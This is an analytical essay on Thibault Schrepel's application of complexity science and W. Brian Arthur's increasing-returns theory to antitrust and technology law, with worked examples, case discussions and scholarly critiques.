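# Thibault Schrepel on complexity science as a basis for antitrust and technology law

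## Complex systems, increasing returns and Schrepel's starting point

Thibault Schrepel is a legal scholar who works on competition in digital markets and the regulation of new technology. VU Amsterdam's staff page *dr. Thibault Schrepel, LLM* lists him as an associate professor of law there, a faculty affiliate of Stanford's CodeX Center and, since January 2026, an adjunct professor at Cornell Tech. He also founded the *Network Law Review*, a journal that applies complexity science to markets and digital law.

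Schrepel holds that markets and technologies are complex adaptive systems, and that the law governing them should build on the science of such systems. In antitrust, the law that restrains monopolies and cartels, he and the law professor Nicolas Petit proposed in 2023 that authorities keep dominant firms uncertain about where the next threat will come from. In technology regulation, he wants rules that include a routine for observing their effects and revising them. Schrepel (2024), in *The evolution of economies, technologies, and other institutions*, gives the example of a speed limit that changes every month depending on whether it has reduced crashes or pollution. In both fields he draws heavily on the economist W. Brian Arthur, who headed the first economics programme at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Schrepel calls himself an "Arthurian".

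### The basic concepts

Complexity science studies systems in which many interacting parts form patterns and then respond to them. Arthur (2013) gives the example of traffic in *Complexity economics*. Cars together form a pattern on the road, and they change position in response to it. A complex adaptive system is one whose members change their behaviour in response to conditions they jointly create. Arthur's best-known example is El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that was pleasant only when it was not too full. If all the customers expect a crowd, they stay at home, and if they all expect an empty room, they come. Any forecast that everyone shares therefore turns out to be wrong, so people keep trying new ones.

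Emergence is the appearance of system-wide patterns that nobody can identify by examining the parts individually. In 1988 Arthur and the computer scientist John Holland took a standard model of stock prices, in which all investors are identical, and replaced the investors with small programs that each made their own forecasts and dropped the ones that worked badly. As Arthur recalls in *Some Background to Complexity Economics*, the economist Tom Sargent bet that prices would settle on the standard solution. At first they appeared to, but a closer comparison revealed bubbles, crashes and periods of high volatility, which real stock markets have and the standard model could not produce.

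Nonlinearity is a lack of proportion between cause and effect. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, considers a government that wants to keep both road and rail freight in use when each gets cheaper as its traffic grows. A small subsidy will not revive the mode that has fallen behind, but a large one shifts the whole market to it and drives the other out.

Feedback loops produce or prevent such jumps. A negative loop dampens a change. Arthur explained in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996) that a coffee planter who expands must eventually plant poorer land, so costs rise and the expansion stops. Many plantations therefore end up sharing the market at a predictable price. A positive loop amplifies a change. The more of someone's friends use PayPal, the more reason that person has to join, and joining gives their other friends more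 reason to do the same.

A product has increasing returns when it becomes cheaper to supply or more useful as more people use it. Software has both properties. By Arthur's figures, the first copy of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later copy $3. The more people ran DOS, Microsoft's earlier operating system, the more programs developers wrote for it. Increasing returns can lead to lock-in, where an early lead keeps users on one technology or firm even if an alternative would serve them better.

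### What antitrust analysis usually assumes

Conventional antitrust analysis suits the coffee trade better than the software trade. An authority that suspects a firm of having too much power first defines the relevant market, the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. It then measures the firm's share of that market and asks whether its rivals are strong enough to hold prices down. This works well if prices and shares have settled into an equilibrium, where nobody has a reason to change course. Arthur gives silver as the easy case, in which a company with more than about 35% of the market can charge monopoly prices and the government is right to step in. Market share is much less informative when a market is about to tip towards one firm.

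Economists had good reasons for assuming equilibrium. Arthur credits the assumption with making the mathematics tractable and grants that it "achieved a great deal". But it excludes exploration, innovation and history from the theory by definition. In *Foundations of Complexity Economics*, Arthur (2021) compares the two approaches. In neoclassical economics, agents optimise within a well-defined problem, and returns diminish. In complexity economics, agents try to make sense of an ill-defined situation, one without a single best answer; returns may increase as well as diminish, and the path already taken matters. He adds that particular studies may be exceptions to these generalisations.

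An authority that defines markets by substitutes can also miss how a firm's power spreads. Microsoft moved its 60 million DOS users to Windows, then to Windows 95, then towards its own online service. These products are mostly complements or successors, so Microsoft's power extended across markets that an authority would treat as separate. Prices are also a poor warning sign, since a firm often wins a market with increasing returns by discounting and then finds it hard to raise the price. Petit and Schrepel call the older approach "neoclassical antitrust", but lawyers had noticed increasing returns long before either of them wrote. Schrepel reports that in the US government's case against Microsoft in the 1990s, the company argued that increasing returns benefit consumers, while the Department of Justice argued that they produce harmful lock-in.

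### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur worked out the mechanism in a paper that economics editors were reluctant to publish. He wrote the first version in 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. According to IIASA, the paper took six years and fourteen rewrites to reach print. Schrepel (2023), in *Being an Arthurian*, quotes Arthur recalling one rejection in which the editors could find no technical fault, "but this is not economics". The final version, Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), has been cited more than 13,000 times, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

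In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Users arrive one at a time, and each permanently chooses whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment. Half are R-types, who lean towards A, and half are S-types, who lean towards B. The payoff also depends on how many earlier users chose the same technology. Arthur imagines an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which users will arrive. That order represents the "historical small events" of his title.

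The numbers that follow are invented. An R-type gets 10 points from A plus 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A, or 8 points from B plus 0.8 for each earlier adopter of B. An S-type gets 8 plus 0.5 per adopter from A, or 10 plus 0.8 per adopter from B. The next user to arrive would then face these payoffs:

| Earlier adopters | R-type: A | R-type: B | S-type: A | S-type: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
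| 5 of A, none of B | 12.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 20 of A, none of B | 20 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| 20 of B, none of A | 10 | 24 | 8 | 26 |

Suppose the first five users are all R-types, a 1 in 32 chance if both types are equally likely. All five choose A. If the sixth user is an S-type, he or she gets 10.5 from A and only 10 from B, and so chooses A despite naturally preferring B. Every later user also chooses A, and its advantage grows with each one. But B improves faster as more people use it. With 20 adopters, B would give an R-type 24 and an S-type 26, while A with the same number would give them 20 and 18. Each user made the best choice available at the time, yet the later ones are stuck with the worse technology. If the first three users had been S-types, a 1 in 8 chance, B would have taken the market instead.

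This example differs from Arthur's basic model, in which the rate of improvement varies between types of user but is the same for both technologies, so only the size of the lead matters. If every rate in the example were 0.5, a lead of five would lock in either technology. Arthur notes separately that unequal rates make an inefficient result easy to reach. For the basic case, he proves that if returns keep rising, one technology must eventually take the whole market, though an observer cannot predict which. Under diminishing returns, users would turn to whichever technology lagged behind, and the market would split evenly whatever order they arrived in. According to Page, the paper is important because it showed that the belief that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

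The model differs from an antitrust case in that it has no firms. Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to all and that nobody can price them strategically. His users cannot wait, and later users' choices do not affect them. If B had an owner who knew that it improved faster, the owner could give it away to the first few users, much as Netscape gave away its browser, and A might never get its lead. The owner of A could use the same tactic to secure the lead. Returns may also stop rising. Arthur found that both technologies can survive if the gains from further adoption level off, and he suspects this happens in ride-hailing, where doubling the number of Ubers would not help much. He ended the 1983 paper by saying that it was still to be shown whether its results held for any part of the actual economy, and economists went on to dispute whether they did.

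### What Schrepel takes from Arthur

Schrepel's two articles on Arthur explain and apply the theory but do not test it. Schrepel defines an Arthurian as someone who sees economies as constantly evolving systems, regards technology as the force that drives them, and works inductively. Arthur studied about 20 technologies, from radar to penicillin, for 12 years before he began writing his book on the subject. Schrepel wants legal scholars to work the same way and take their questions from the world outside the law, for instance from interviews with the people a rule binds, before they turn to judgments and statutes. In the 2023 version, he reminds readers that he is a lawyer and hopes that economists will complete the picture.

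Schrepel takes from Arthur's book the idea that new technologies arise as combinations of existing ones. He concludes that a rule aimed at one component affects everything built on it. A law that weakens encryption, for example, affects every service that encrypts. He therefore prefers regulating uses and users to regulating technical features, and favors closely watching the components on which many others depend. Arthur also counts institutions, including laws, as technologies in a broad sense. On this view, technology and institutions belong to one system and keep changing each other, so legislators cannot expect the conditions for which they designed a rule to stay the same.

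Schrepel also concludes that, because technology made the modern world, regulation should first and foremost ensure technology's survival and the conditions for more of it. He accepts that regulators must deal with the problems technologies cause, and may consider banning those with only adverse effects. But this conclusion follows less easily from Arthur's theory, because putting technology's survival first is a value judgement. Combining technologies can produce harmful ones as well as useful ones, and the theory does not rank them.

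Other scholars brought complexity science to law before Schrepel. J.B. Ruhl, Daniel Katz and others studied law itself as a complex system, in which courts follow earlier courts, statutes refer to other statutes, and the people subject to the rules lobby to change them. Researchers have, for example, mapped the citations between judgments as networks to find the landmark cases at the centre. Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024) review the results in *CompLex*. Much of this work describes how legal systems behave. In *Why complexity?*, Schrepel commits his journal to also asking how the science should inform the content of legal rules.

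Schrepel's most practical lesson, in *Complexity Science for Antitrust Lawyers*, is that where returns increase, policymakers need to interfere little if they act early but need stronger remedies if they act late. With the invented numbers, an S-type prefers A by half a point after five adoptions of A. A subsidy slightly larger than that persuades the next S-type to choose B, and that one adoption is enough for a following S-type to choose B unaided. After 20 adoptions of A, an S-type prefers A by 8 points, and the government would have to subsidise eleven S-types in a row before another chose B unaided.

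Intervention is easiest early on, when an authority also knows least. After five adoptions nobody could tell that B would improve faster, and Arthur warns that a planner cannot know in advance which technology will turn out best. Schrepel answers that policymakers need not pick a winner and can instead keep opportunities open for several technologies, for example by lowering legal barriers to entry. This policy is safer but weaker, since it would not help B in the example, where no barrier existed and the order of arrival determined the outcome.

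Schrepel suggests using agent-based models to judge how much intervention a market needs. In these simulations, such as Arthur's model of a stock market, many different actors learn as they go. If repeated runs end differently, the market is fragile and a light rule may be enough to move it, but if they all end alike, only a major change will. In 2023, Schrepel asked Arthur how to keep such a simulation of competition law from going badly wrong. Arthur advised building a simple one, rerunning it under varied assumptions until its behaviour made intuitive sense, and then checking where reality fits. This may well improve an official's judgement, though it is hard to see a court ordering a remedy based on it.

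In Schrepel's account, positive feedback unsettles firms in the short run and forces them to find new strategies, which he counts as competition, but over a longer period it can lock the market in. The 2023 texts describe this lock-in as positive loops turning into negative ones, which is confusing, because in Arthur's model the market locks in because the positive loop never stops. The 2024 article omits that description and contains a more usable test, which is to identify the source of the increasing returns, such as users or computing power, and treat as harmful any strategy that shuts competitors out of it. Schrepel also asks authorities to watch how firms adapt to the rules, and he faults the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, as unable to adjust to its own effects. The short article that makes this criticism gives no evidence for it, but he later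 scored eight EU laws for their capacity to adapt.

Arthur's advice to antitrust authorities in 1996 was more cautious. He favoured "a high degree of regulatory restraint" and proposed two principles. Authorities should not penalise success, and they should not let a firm that dominates one technology start ahead in the next. He thought lock-in lasts only as long as a given wave of technology. Schrepel's test comes close to the second principle and has the same main difficulty, since a firm that attracts users with a better product also leaves fewer of them for its rivals. An authority therefore needs some way to distinguish winning users from shutting rivals out. In his article with Petit, Schrepel tries to do this by examining how much uncertainty the leading firm still faces.

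## Petit and Schrepel's case for antitrust that preserves uncertainty

In *Complexity-minded antitrust* (2023), Petit and Schrepel argue that a firm with few direct rivals can still be under strong competitive pressure if it cannot predict where the next threat will come from. They take their idea of uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they do not. A firm facing uncertainty cannot calculate its best strategy, so it has to keep trying new ones. Petit and Schrepel want antitrust to protect this pressure as well as rivalry.

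### The charge against the existing schools

Petit and Schrepel criticize neoclassical antitrust for relying on equilibrium and separate markets. They also say that authorities largely ignore competition for workers and capital, and treat technology as a minor concern.

Petit and Schrepel give several examples of the odd results. In its 2018 Android decision, the European Commission found that Apple and Google did not compete in the same relevant market. They ask whether the Commission would then presume that a merger between the two was lawful. British authorities treated Giphy, a library of animated images, as a close competitor of Facebook, though a decade earlier they had declined to treat Instagram as even a potential competitor.

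Some of the examples are weaker than others. Merger review also covers firms that do not compete, so the Commission would have had other grounds for examining an Apple–Google deal. Petit and Schrepel also say that Google's payments to Apple for a preinstalled search engine could not exclude anyone, because Google had no serious competitor. This is hard to reconcile with their own theory, since a payment that keeps future search engines away from users removes the kind of unpredictable threat they want to preserve.

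Petit and Schrepel are just as critical of the reformers, whom they describe in short, polemical portraits. Neo-Brandeisians, named after the early twentieth-century judge Louis Brandeis, see the power of large platforms as structural. Petit and Schrepel agree that structure matters, but accuse them of treating all large digital firms alike and of prescribing break-ups that assume diminishing returns. Neo-Chicagoans, the heirs of a school sceptical of antitrust, infer from growing output that digital markets are efficient, and they dismiss lock-in as a fable. Petit and Schrepel have more sympathy for the followers of Joseph Schumpeter, who regard innovation as the main form of competition, but complain that they hardly ever discuss antitrust.

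### Competition at three levels

Petit and Schrepel propose that officials look for competition at three levels. In an industry, firms with related products try to keep up with one another's finances, management and technology. In a market, firms with substitutable products compete for share. Inside a firm, divisions both compete and cooperate, as WhatsApp and Messenger do within Meta. What happens at one level can change the others.

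Netflix is their main example. In 2004 it rented out DVDs by post, and its chief rivals were Blockbuster and Walmart. A year later it realised that faster internet connections and cloud services would make online delivery more important than discs. It began streaming in 2007 and moved to Amazon's cloud in 2008. By 2013 it was producing its own shows and competing with film studios. Today its rivals include Disney+, Apple TV and Amazon, which had supplied its computing. So changes in the wider industry led Netflix to reorganise itself, which brought it new rivals.

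Petit and Schrepel concede that one anecdote cannot establish a general rule. This one does show that an official who studied only DVD rental in 2005 would have missed the biggest force acting on Netflix. But it does not separate the effects of uncertainty from those of ordinary rivalry, because Netflix was still fighting a price war with Blockbuster in 2006.

### Why uncertainty might make firms compete

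Some firms respond to uncertainty by diversifying, exploring and innovating, while others try to escape it by colluding or locking in their customers. Existing law already blocks some ways of escaping it. Cartel law deters competitors from telling one another their plans, and merger control stops one owner from taking over a whole market. Petit and Schrepel would make uncertainty an aim of antitrust in its own right, because rivalry does not guarantee it. A firm with several competitors may be so clearly superior that it has nothing to fear, while a monopolist may fear a product that nobody yet counts as a substitute.

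The weak step in the argument is the inference that uncertainty makes firms try harder. A firm that cannot tell which technology will win may postpone a large investment until it knows more. Petit and Schrepel address a related worry, that antitrust action makes property and contracts less secure. They reply that it does so narrowly and case by case, with little effect on incentives. They also say that they want uncertainty about how a firm can best make its profits, not unclear rules. How often that uncertainty leads to innovation and how often to delay remains an open question.

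Petit and Schrepel also don't explain how to measure uncertainty. They would impose duties on firms exposed to "insufficient levels of uncertainty", but they give no unit, threshold or list of indicators. They expect case studies and simulations to reveal patterns over time. Until then, two officials could examine the same firm and disagree about whether it faced enough uncertainty. Internal documents might help, since uncertainty depends on what managers can foresee, but managers who expect an investigation have an incentive to exaggerate the threat from competitors.

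### How feedback starts

According to Petit and Schrepel, "random" events set off positive feedback, and increasing returns amplify it. These events include PayPal's 1999 offer of $10 to new users who joined, Google's introduction of search advertising, and Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Petit and Schrepel define a random event as a fact, often a known one, whose possible outcomes are all equally likely. But if the outcomes are equally likely, their probabilities are known, and Knight would call that risk rather than uncertainty. The definition also fits badly with another of their examples, Apple's anticipation of the success of small devices, which was a strategy rather than a chance event. Arthur's definition of small events as those outside an observer's knowledge is easier to use. Under either definition, authorities cannot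 predict which event will tip a market, so they should study past feedback loops and learn to recognise which kinds keep a market open and which close it.

### The freeze-or-shake test

Petit and Schrepel's test of legality is whether a firm's conduct "freezes or shakes the market". They borrow Arthur's comparison of the official to a park ranger, who looks after a process without choosing where it ends. Such an official may be satisfied when one monopoly replaces another, as long as the market keeps changing.

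Petit and Schrepel propose two main remedies. An authority can impose a duty to deal, which makes a dominant firm share an input so that rivals can build new products with it. Or it can impose a line-of-business restriction, which stops the dominant firm from using its strength to enter other markets, leaving alternatives outside the firm room to grow. They admit that both can backfire. When regulators in Western Europe gave new telecoms companies access to the incumbents' networks, the newcomers invested in copper as the incumbents had, which delayed fibre. A line-of-business restriction may leave two separate monopolies, and it may also keep out firms that would unsettle others. If an authority had confined Amazon to retail and cloud computing, Netflix would have had one fewer powerful rival.

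Petit and Schrepel go further for markets with increasing returns, where they would replace the prohibition on abuse of dominance with one on conduct that slows the competition to become the monopolist. They would also let an authority intervene later if users are locked in to an inefficient winner, provided it shows that the monopoly has exhausted its increasing returns and that a competing system can still deliver more.

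This condition is very hard to meet. In the previous section's invented example, technology B would serve users better than technology A, but A never exhausts its increasing returns, so the authority could never act. Petit and Schrepel say elsewhere that no test exists for telling superior systems from inferior ones, and that aiming at uncertainty removes the need for one, but their condition requires that comparison.

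They also claim that bans on price-fixing make sense only under increasing returns. Under decreasing returns, they argue, a cartel keeps several suppliers in business and limits consumption. This argument fails. Suppose many coffee growers face rising costs, so that the first sack costs $1 to grow, the second $2, and so on. Buyers would take 120 sacks if coffee were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Competing growers sell 60 sacks at $60, but a cartel makes the most profit by selling 40 sacks at $80. The cartel leaves 20 sacks ungrown, although for each of them some buyer would have paid at least what it cost to grow. Limiting consumption is a benefit only when consumption harms someone, as driving does on a congested road. The claim also conflicts with their own standard, since a cartel reduces uncertainty whether returns are increasing or decreasing.

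Finally, they would divide the work between antitrust authorities, who would unfreeze markets, and regulators, who would "cool off" harmful changes, such as the financial innovations that led to the subprime crisis or the growth of advertising that invades privacy. This would spare antitrust officials from weighing goals outside their expertise. It is less clear who should act when one practice raises both kinds of concern, as Facebook's use of data did.

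### Facebook and iTunes

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from letting people use its network only if it could collect their data from services such as WhatsApp and Instagram and combine them with their Facebook accounts without their consent (Bundeskartellamt, *Facebook, Exploitative business terms pursuant to Section 19(1) GWB*, 2019). Petit and Schrepel describe this as a case about extracting too much data. They would have asked whether combining the data consolidated Facebook's position or unsettled the market. They doubt that it consolidated Facebook's position, because TikTok was competing hard and Facebook was struggling to attract new users.

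However, the decline in users that they cite dates from February 2022, three years after the decision, so an official applying the test in 2019 would not have had that evidence. Facebook's difficulties also do not show the effect of the data practice, since the company might have declined sooner without it. And the authority did have a theory about entrenchment, one that comes close to a freezing argument. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that combining the data had helped Facebook build a unique database on each user and so gain market power, as PYMNTS reported.

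Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2020 and the EU's Court of Justice in 2023 backed the Bundeskartellamt on matters of principle, according to its *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024). Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, introduced an accounts centre where users decide whether to link their accounts. It also withdrew its appeal, which made the decision final, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*. Conventional law thus gave users a choice about their data without any finding on whether the market had frozen.

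The test works better on Apple. Apple repeatedly blocked songs that people had bought outside iTunes by changing its encryption. When RealNetworks, a rival music company, found a way to restore compatibility, Apple shut it out again. Petit and Schrepel conclude that Apple froze the market. They would have barred it from making changes that broke compatibility outsiders had achieved using public information. This narrow remedy would have left Apple free to improve its product in other ways. Still, streaming later displaced music downloads. Apple may have frozen the market for downloads while the wider music industry kept changing, and Petit and Schrepel do not say which of the two should decide the case.

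Petit and Schrepel say Apple's refusals triggered a "negative feedback loop" and use the same term for the possibility that Facebook was consolidating its dominance. By their own definition, negative feedback pulls firms back to their initial equilibrium and no leader emerges. A firm that keeps extending its lead is an example of positive feedback.

Schrepel's later definition of negative feedback, in *Toward A Working Theory of Ecosystems in Antitrust Law* (2024), offers a partial defence. It covers whatever reduces deviations from a set point, as a fever helps return the body to health. If Apple's dominance is the set point, each compatible rival is a deviation, and Apple's response corrects it. This explains the iTunes example and Schrepel's puzzling remark that positive loops can turn into negative ones. It does not explain the Facebook example, because a company "further consolidating"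 its position is moving away from any set point. Officials would do better to ask who is losing access to users than to classify the loop.

### What the authors find in older cases

Petit and Schrepel look for similar reasoning in past judgments to show that American courts could adopt their approach. They present these similarities only as analogies and do not claim that any court applied complexity science.

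In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper with a local monopoly had acted unlawfully by refusing to deal with advertisers who planned to use a nearby radio station. Petit and Schrepel say that newspapers and radio were not in the same product market, so the Court had to recognise competition at the level of the industry. But the two may well have been substitutes for a local shop deciding where to advertise, in which case an ordinary market definition would have led to the same result.

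*Brown Shoe* (1962) is a more surprising choice, because many experts consider it the worst opinion in antitrust history. The Supreme Court blocked a merger that would have given the combined company only about 5 to 10% of the market, partly because it feared having to approve similar mergers later. Petit and Schrepel think this limit was probably too low. If twenty firms with 5% each paired off, the ten resulting firms would have 10% each and would probably still compete. But Petit and Schrepel approve of the Court's concern about precedent. Later courts must treat like cases alike, so a judgment can be a small event that starts a feedback loop.

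In *FTC v. Staples* (1997), a district court blocked the merger of the office-supply chains Staples and Office Depot. It found that a new entrant would struggle to match their economies of scale, but expressed regret because both chains had served consumers well. Petit and Schrepel read the case as a lesson in preserving alternatives when returns increase. But merger analysis routinely treats scale as a barrier to entry, and the court also relied on evidence that Staples charged more in cities without a competing superstore. Their praise for the decision also fits awkwardly with their framework, in which laws against mergers to monopoly do not make sense under increasing returns.

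### Generative AI

Schrepel applied the approach to generative AI in March 2024. He divides the field into four layers: infrastructure such as chips and cloud computing, foundation models, applications, and users. Antitrust agencies were then focused mostly on infrastructure because they thought weak competition there would affect every layer above it. Schrepel agrees but thinks this view leaves out how firms respond. A developer that depends on a few chip suppliers has reason to invest in its own chips, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking $7 trillion to do so. This example supports his point less than he suggests, because few companies can escape a supplier if doing so takes trillions of dollars.

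His most original idea here is "increasing returns by proxy". Foundation models have strong increasing returns because more users bring in more revenue, which pays for better data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Infrastructure does not have strong increasing returns of its own, because component costs limit its economies of scale. But if increasing returns lead a handful of models to dominate, the infrastructure they rely on will become concentrated too. High concentration among cloud providers would therefore not prove that they had excluded anyone, and an authority would first have to look at the foundation models that rely on them.

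Schrepel considers users the source of increasing returns in generative AI. His test is whether a practice shuts rivals out of that source, so a product update that cuts them off from users would be a priority. This test is more precise than the freeze-or-shake test because officials can usually find out whether a rival lost access to users and why. He considers pricing practices less important. But a well-funded company can also draw users away from its rivals by pricing below cost, and early users matter most under increasing returns.

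### Simulations and the tools agencies use

Agent-based models could in principle supply some of the evidence that the 2023 article lacks. Petit and Schrepel write that complexity science "was never deployed in an antitrust context", though a footnote lists several earlier articles that discussed its usefulness. *The evolvability of business and the role of antitrust* (2012) had already proposed testing antitrust policies in such models, with enforcers included as participants. It cited Leigh Tesfatsion's simulation of US wholesale electricity markets, built to test a market design that the federal energy regulator had proposed in 2003.

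Schrepel later built a model with John Schuler that simulates people searching for information online, which he describes in the Network Law Review's *Privacy or Antitrust First?* Some users care only about privacy, some only about the quality of results, and most about both. In the model, they start with one search engine, Google, which favours quality. The modellers can then add a more private but slower competitor, VPNs that hide users' identities, a right to have personal data deleted, and a right to transfer data to another service. Users watch what their peers do and keep reconsidering their choices.

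Use of Google depended on the order of the rules and was highest when the deletion rule came before the transfer rule. The private competitor, modelled on DuckDuckGo, did better in the reverse order, because the transfer rule produced learning effects that later deletion did not fully cancel. The privacy measures also helped Google by making it more acceptable to users who cared about privacy. If real markets behave like this, privacy regulators and antitrust authorities cannot work separately, although the authors' division of labour might suggest that they can.

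That is a useful hypothesis, but not yet a forecast. Schrepel and Schuler recommend that regulators link such models to real-world data, write rules that a computer can process, and protect the rights of the defence. *Regulating data platforms from a value of data approach*, another agent-based study, warns that such simulations do not accurately forecast market outcomes.

Antitrust agencies have adopted computational tools quickly. In October 2026 Schrepel wrote that more than eighty now use them, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Schrepel on The Next Five Years of Computational Antitrust* (2026). These tools are not necessarily complexity models. *Computational Antitrust*, an analysis of reports from 25 agencies, describes mostly pattern-finding and document work. The most common specific use is detecting bid-rigging, in which companies secretly coordinate their offers for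 public contracts. Spain's system looks for suspicious bids with machine learning, France's lets staff question a database of past cases in ordinary language, and Chile's monitors the prices of more than 80,000 products. The analysis also warns that agencies may come to favour the violations their software can find. That would be a poor outcome by Petit and Schrepel's standards, because a future competitor that never emerges leaves no data to analyse, unlike bids for public contracts.

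The tools are becoming easier to judge, since some agencies now publish error rates, as Schrepel and Ribera Martinez (2026) report in *Computational Antitrust Worldwide*, their latest survey of thirty agencies. They also report that limited access to data holds agencies back more than technique does. Some agencies have begun experiments on algorithmic collusion, according to the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026). These experiments may bring enforcement closest to complexity science, because pricing programs that react to one another can reach high prices without anyone agreeing on them.

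## What other scholars dispute about complexity in antitrust

Few scholars have answered Petit and Schrepel directly. A competition economist wrote a short reply in 2022. In 2024, one law professor devoted an article to their proposal, and another criticised it in a footnote. Most of the other relevant arguments come from older disputes about lock-in and legal certainty that were not about Schrepel's work.

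### Does complexity add anything to economics?

In *What Antitrust Scholars Can Learn from the Bronze Age Collapse*, Hanspach (2022) compares the proposal with a debate among historians about why several Mediterranean civilisations collapsed in the twelfth century BC. Scholars used to blame the Sea Peoples, invaders of unknown origin, mainly because of statements attributed to the Egyptian pharaoh of the time. Later researchers suggested famine and disease as well, though neither explains the collapse alone. Complexity theory offered a way to combine the causes. Eric Cline, a historian of the period, thought it might be useful but wondered whether it was more than "a fancy way to state a fairly obvious fact".

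Hanspach similarly worries that complexity theory can explain why a prediction in antitrust failed but gives authorities no way to foresee the events that cause such failures. He imagines a manager at an aircraft company who sees a robot at a trade fair and decides to fund a robotics project. No standard merger model would have predicted the resulting rise in research spending, and authorities can't read managers' minds to anticipate it.

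Hanspach adds that economists' dynamic models already contain feedback loops, and that even static models can show indirect effects. A typical merger review looks only three to five years ahead, and he argues that a simple model may be good enough for that. He thinks a model that is right on average is better than having no idea. Extra detail costs money, so in his view an authority should add it only if the benefits justify the expense. He grants that Petit and Schrepel are concerned with more than mergers, since they count market regulation as part of antitrust.

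Hanspach is right that feedback is not new to economists. Arthur's model of competing technologies is itself a short piece of mathematics. But Hanspach also concedes that economists may not always use these tools where they should, which is much of Petit and Schrepel's complaint.

Šmejkal, in *Digitisation and EU Competition Law*, offers a better defence of the complexity approach. He accepts that neoclassical economists have long taken account of monopoly and game theory, but objects that officials still judge markets against an ideal of direct rivalry. An authority with an excellent dynamic model could still count it as a failure when one monopoly replaces another. On this view, complexity changes what officials regard as a healthy market, whether or not it improves their predictions.

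Someone could test whether complexity science improves predictions in antitrust. Petit and Schrepel admit that their claim is "necessarily fragile" without trials in real cases, and say the same of the claim that complexity has little to offer. Hanspach's main positive proposal is that authorities review their past decisions more often, to learn whether a wrong prediction came from a poor tool or an honest mistake. Those reviews would supply some of the evidence for such a test.

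When prices rise after an authority clears a merger, the cause may be an event the authority could hardly have predicted, such as the Ever Given blocking the Suez Canal in 2021. But if its predictions for many mergers err in the same direction, the tool it used to make them is probably at fault. Researchers could then rerun those cases in an agent-based model to see whether it predicts better. Neither Hanspach nor Petit and Schrepel try this for any merger.

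### Who applied complexity to antitrust first?

Petit and Schrepel's statement that complexity science was "never deployed" in antitrust needs qualifying. The articles in their footnote all date from 2006, and none is by Ioannis Lianos, a law professor at University College London. In *Minding Competition in Complex Adaptive Social Systems* (2024), Lianos lists two of his own works from 2019 on competition law and the complex economy. He also explains feedback loops, increasing returns and tipping points to competition lawyers in a set of slides, *Next Generation Competition*.

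Lianos's work does not refute the statement if "deployed" means that an authority decided a case this way. He wrote in 2024 that his own concepts still needed more work before they could have empirical significance. But the footnote is an incomplete account of the scholarship, and it omits the scholar whose conclusions differ most from theirs.

### What should the law aim at?

Lianos agrees that equilibrium thinking misleads competition lawyers, but he faults complexity economists for treating the economy as a product of technology alone. He quotes Arthur's remark that the economy "is an expression of its technologies" and replies that laws, customs and personal ties shape markets too. He therefore writes of complex adaptive *social* systems. The criticism applies more to Arthur's phrase than to Schrepel, who holds that technology and institutions keep changing each other.

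He comments directly but briefly on Petit and Schrepel in a footnote, where he calls their approach "narrower" than his own and says that the Santa Fe school seems to criticise neoclassical economics from a neoliberal standpoint. Petit and Schrepel quote Friedrich Hayek, a defender of free markets, several times. But the neoliberal label proves little about their remedies, which include forcing a dominant firm to share its inputs with rivals, a clear intervention in the market.

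The deeper difference is about power. Lianos wants competition law to preserve polyarchy, a state in which power has many centres. To measure power, he borrows from sociology the idea that one party depends on another to the extent that it wants something the other controls and cannot get it elsewhere.

Two invented cases show how far this aim can differ from the aim of preserving uncertainty. In the first, a phone maker runs the only app store on its phones, and a small developer earns all its income there. The phone maker fears that a new device will replace phones, so it spends heavily on research. By Petit and Schrepel's standard, the company is under healthy pressure. But the developer cannot refuse a higher commission, which is a problem by Lianos's standard. In the second case, a dozen bakers in a town have sold the same bread for decades and expect to continue. Nobody depends on any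 one baker, so Lianos would have little to object to, but Petit and Schrepel might think the market has too little uncertainty.

A good simulation could estimate how a cap on the store's commission would affect the developer's income and the phone maker's research. An official would still have to judge how much research is worth giving up to make the developer less dependent, because complexity science can only inform that choice. Both sides more or less accept this. Lianos presents polyarchy as a normative standpoint, and Petit and Schrepel list change as their "normative preference".

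Lianos's aim is also much broader. He wants authorities to consider people as citizens and workers as well as consumers, and to take account of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. To compare these concerns, he draws on the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who studied how people justify their actions by different standards, such as price, technical efficiency or equality. He hopes researchers will develop indicators for each. But officials would still have to decide how many jobs are worth a given rise in prices, and two honest officials could decide very differently. Petit and Schrepel avoid much of this difficulty by leaving privacy and other harms to regulators, who must then weigh them.

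EU policy has been moving in a third direction. Šmejkal counted words in three recent EU competition documents, including the Digital Markets Act. Openness or contestability appeared 65 times, fairness 20 times, efficiency 11 times and welfare not at all. He thinks contestability overlaps with uncertainty but differs from it, because a firm may also worry about where investors will put their money or which company will hire a leading team of scientists.

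In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Lianos draws a further conclusion from complexity that sounds like the opposite of Petit and Schrepel's. He argues for the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious threat before they have firm proof of harm. Complex systems can change suddenly and irreversibly, so an authority that waits for proof may act too late. He suggests giving more weight to evidence of grave harm and accepting some mistaken interventions to miss fewer real dangers. Authorities would proceed in steps and learn as they went.

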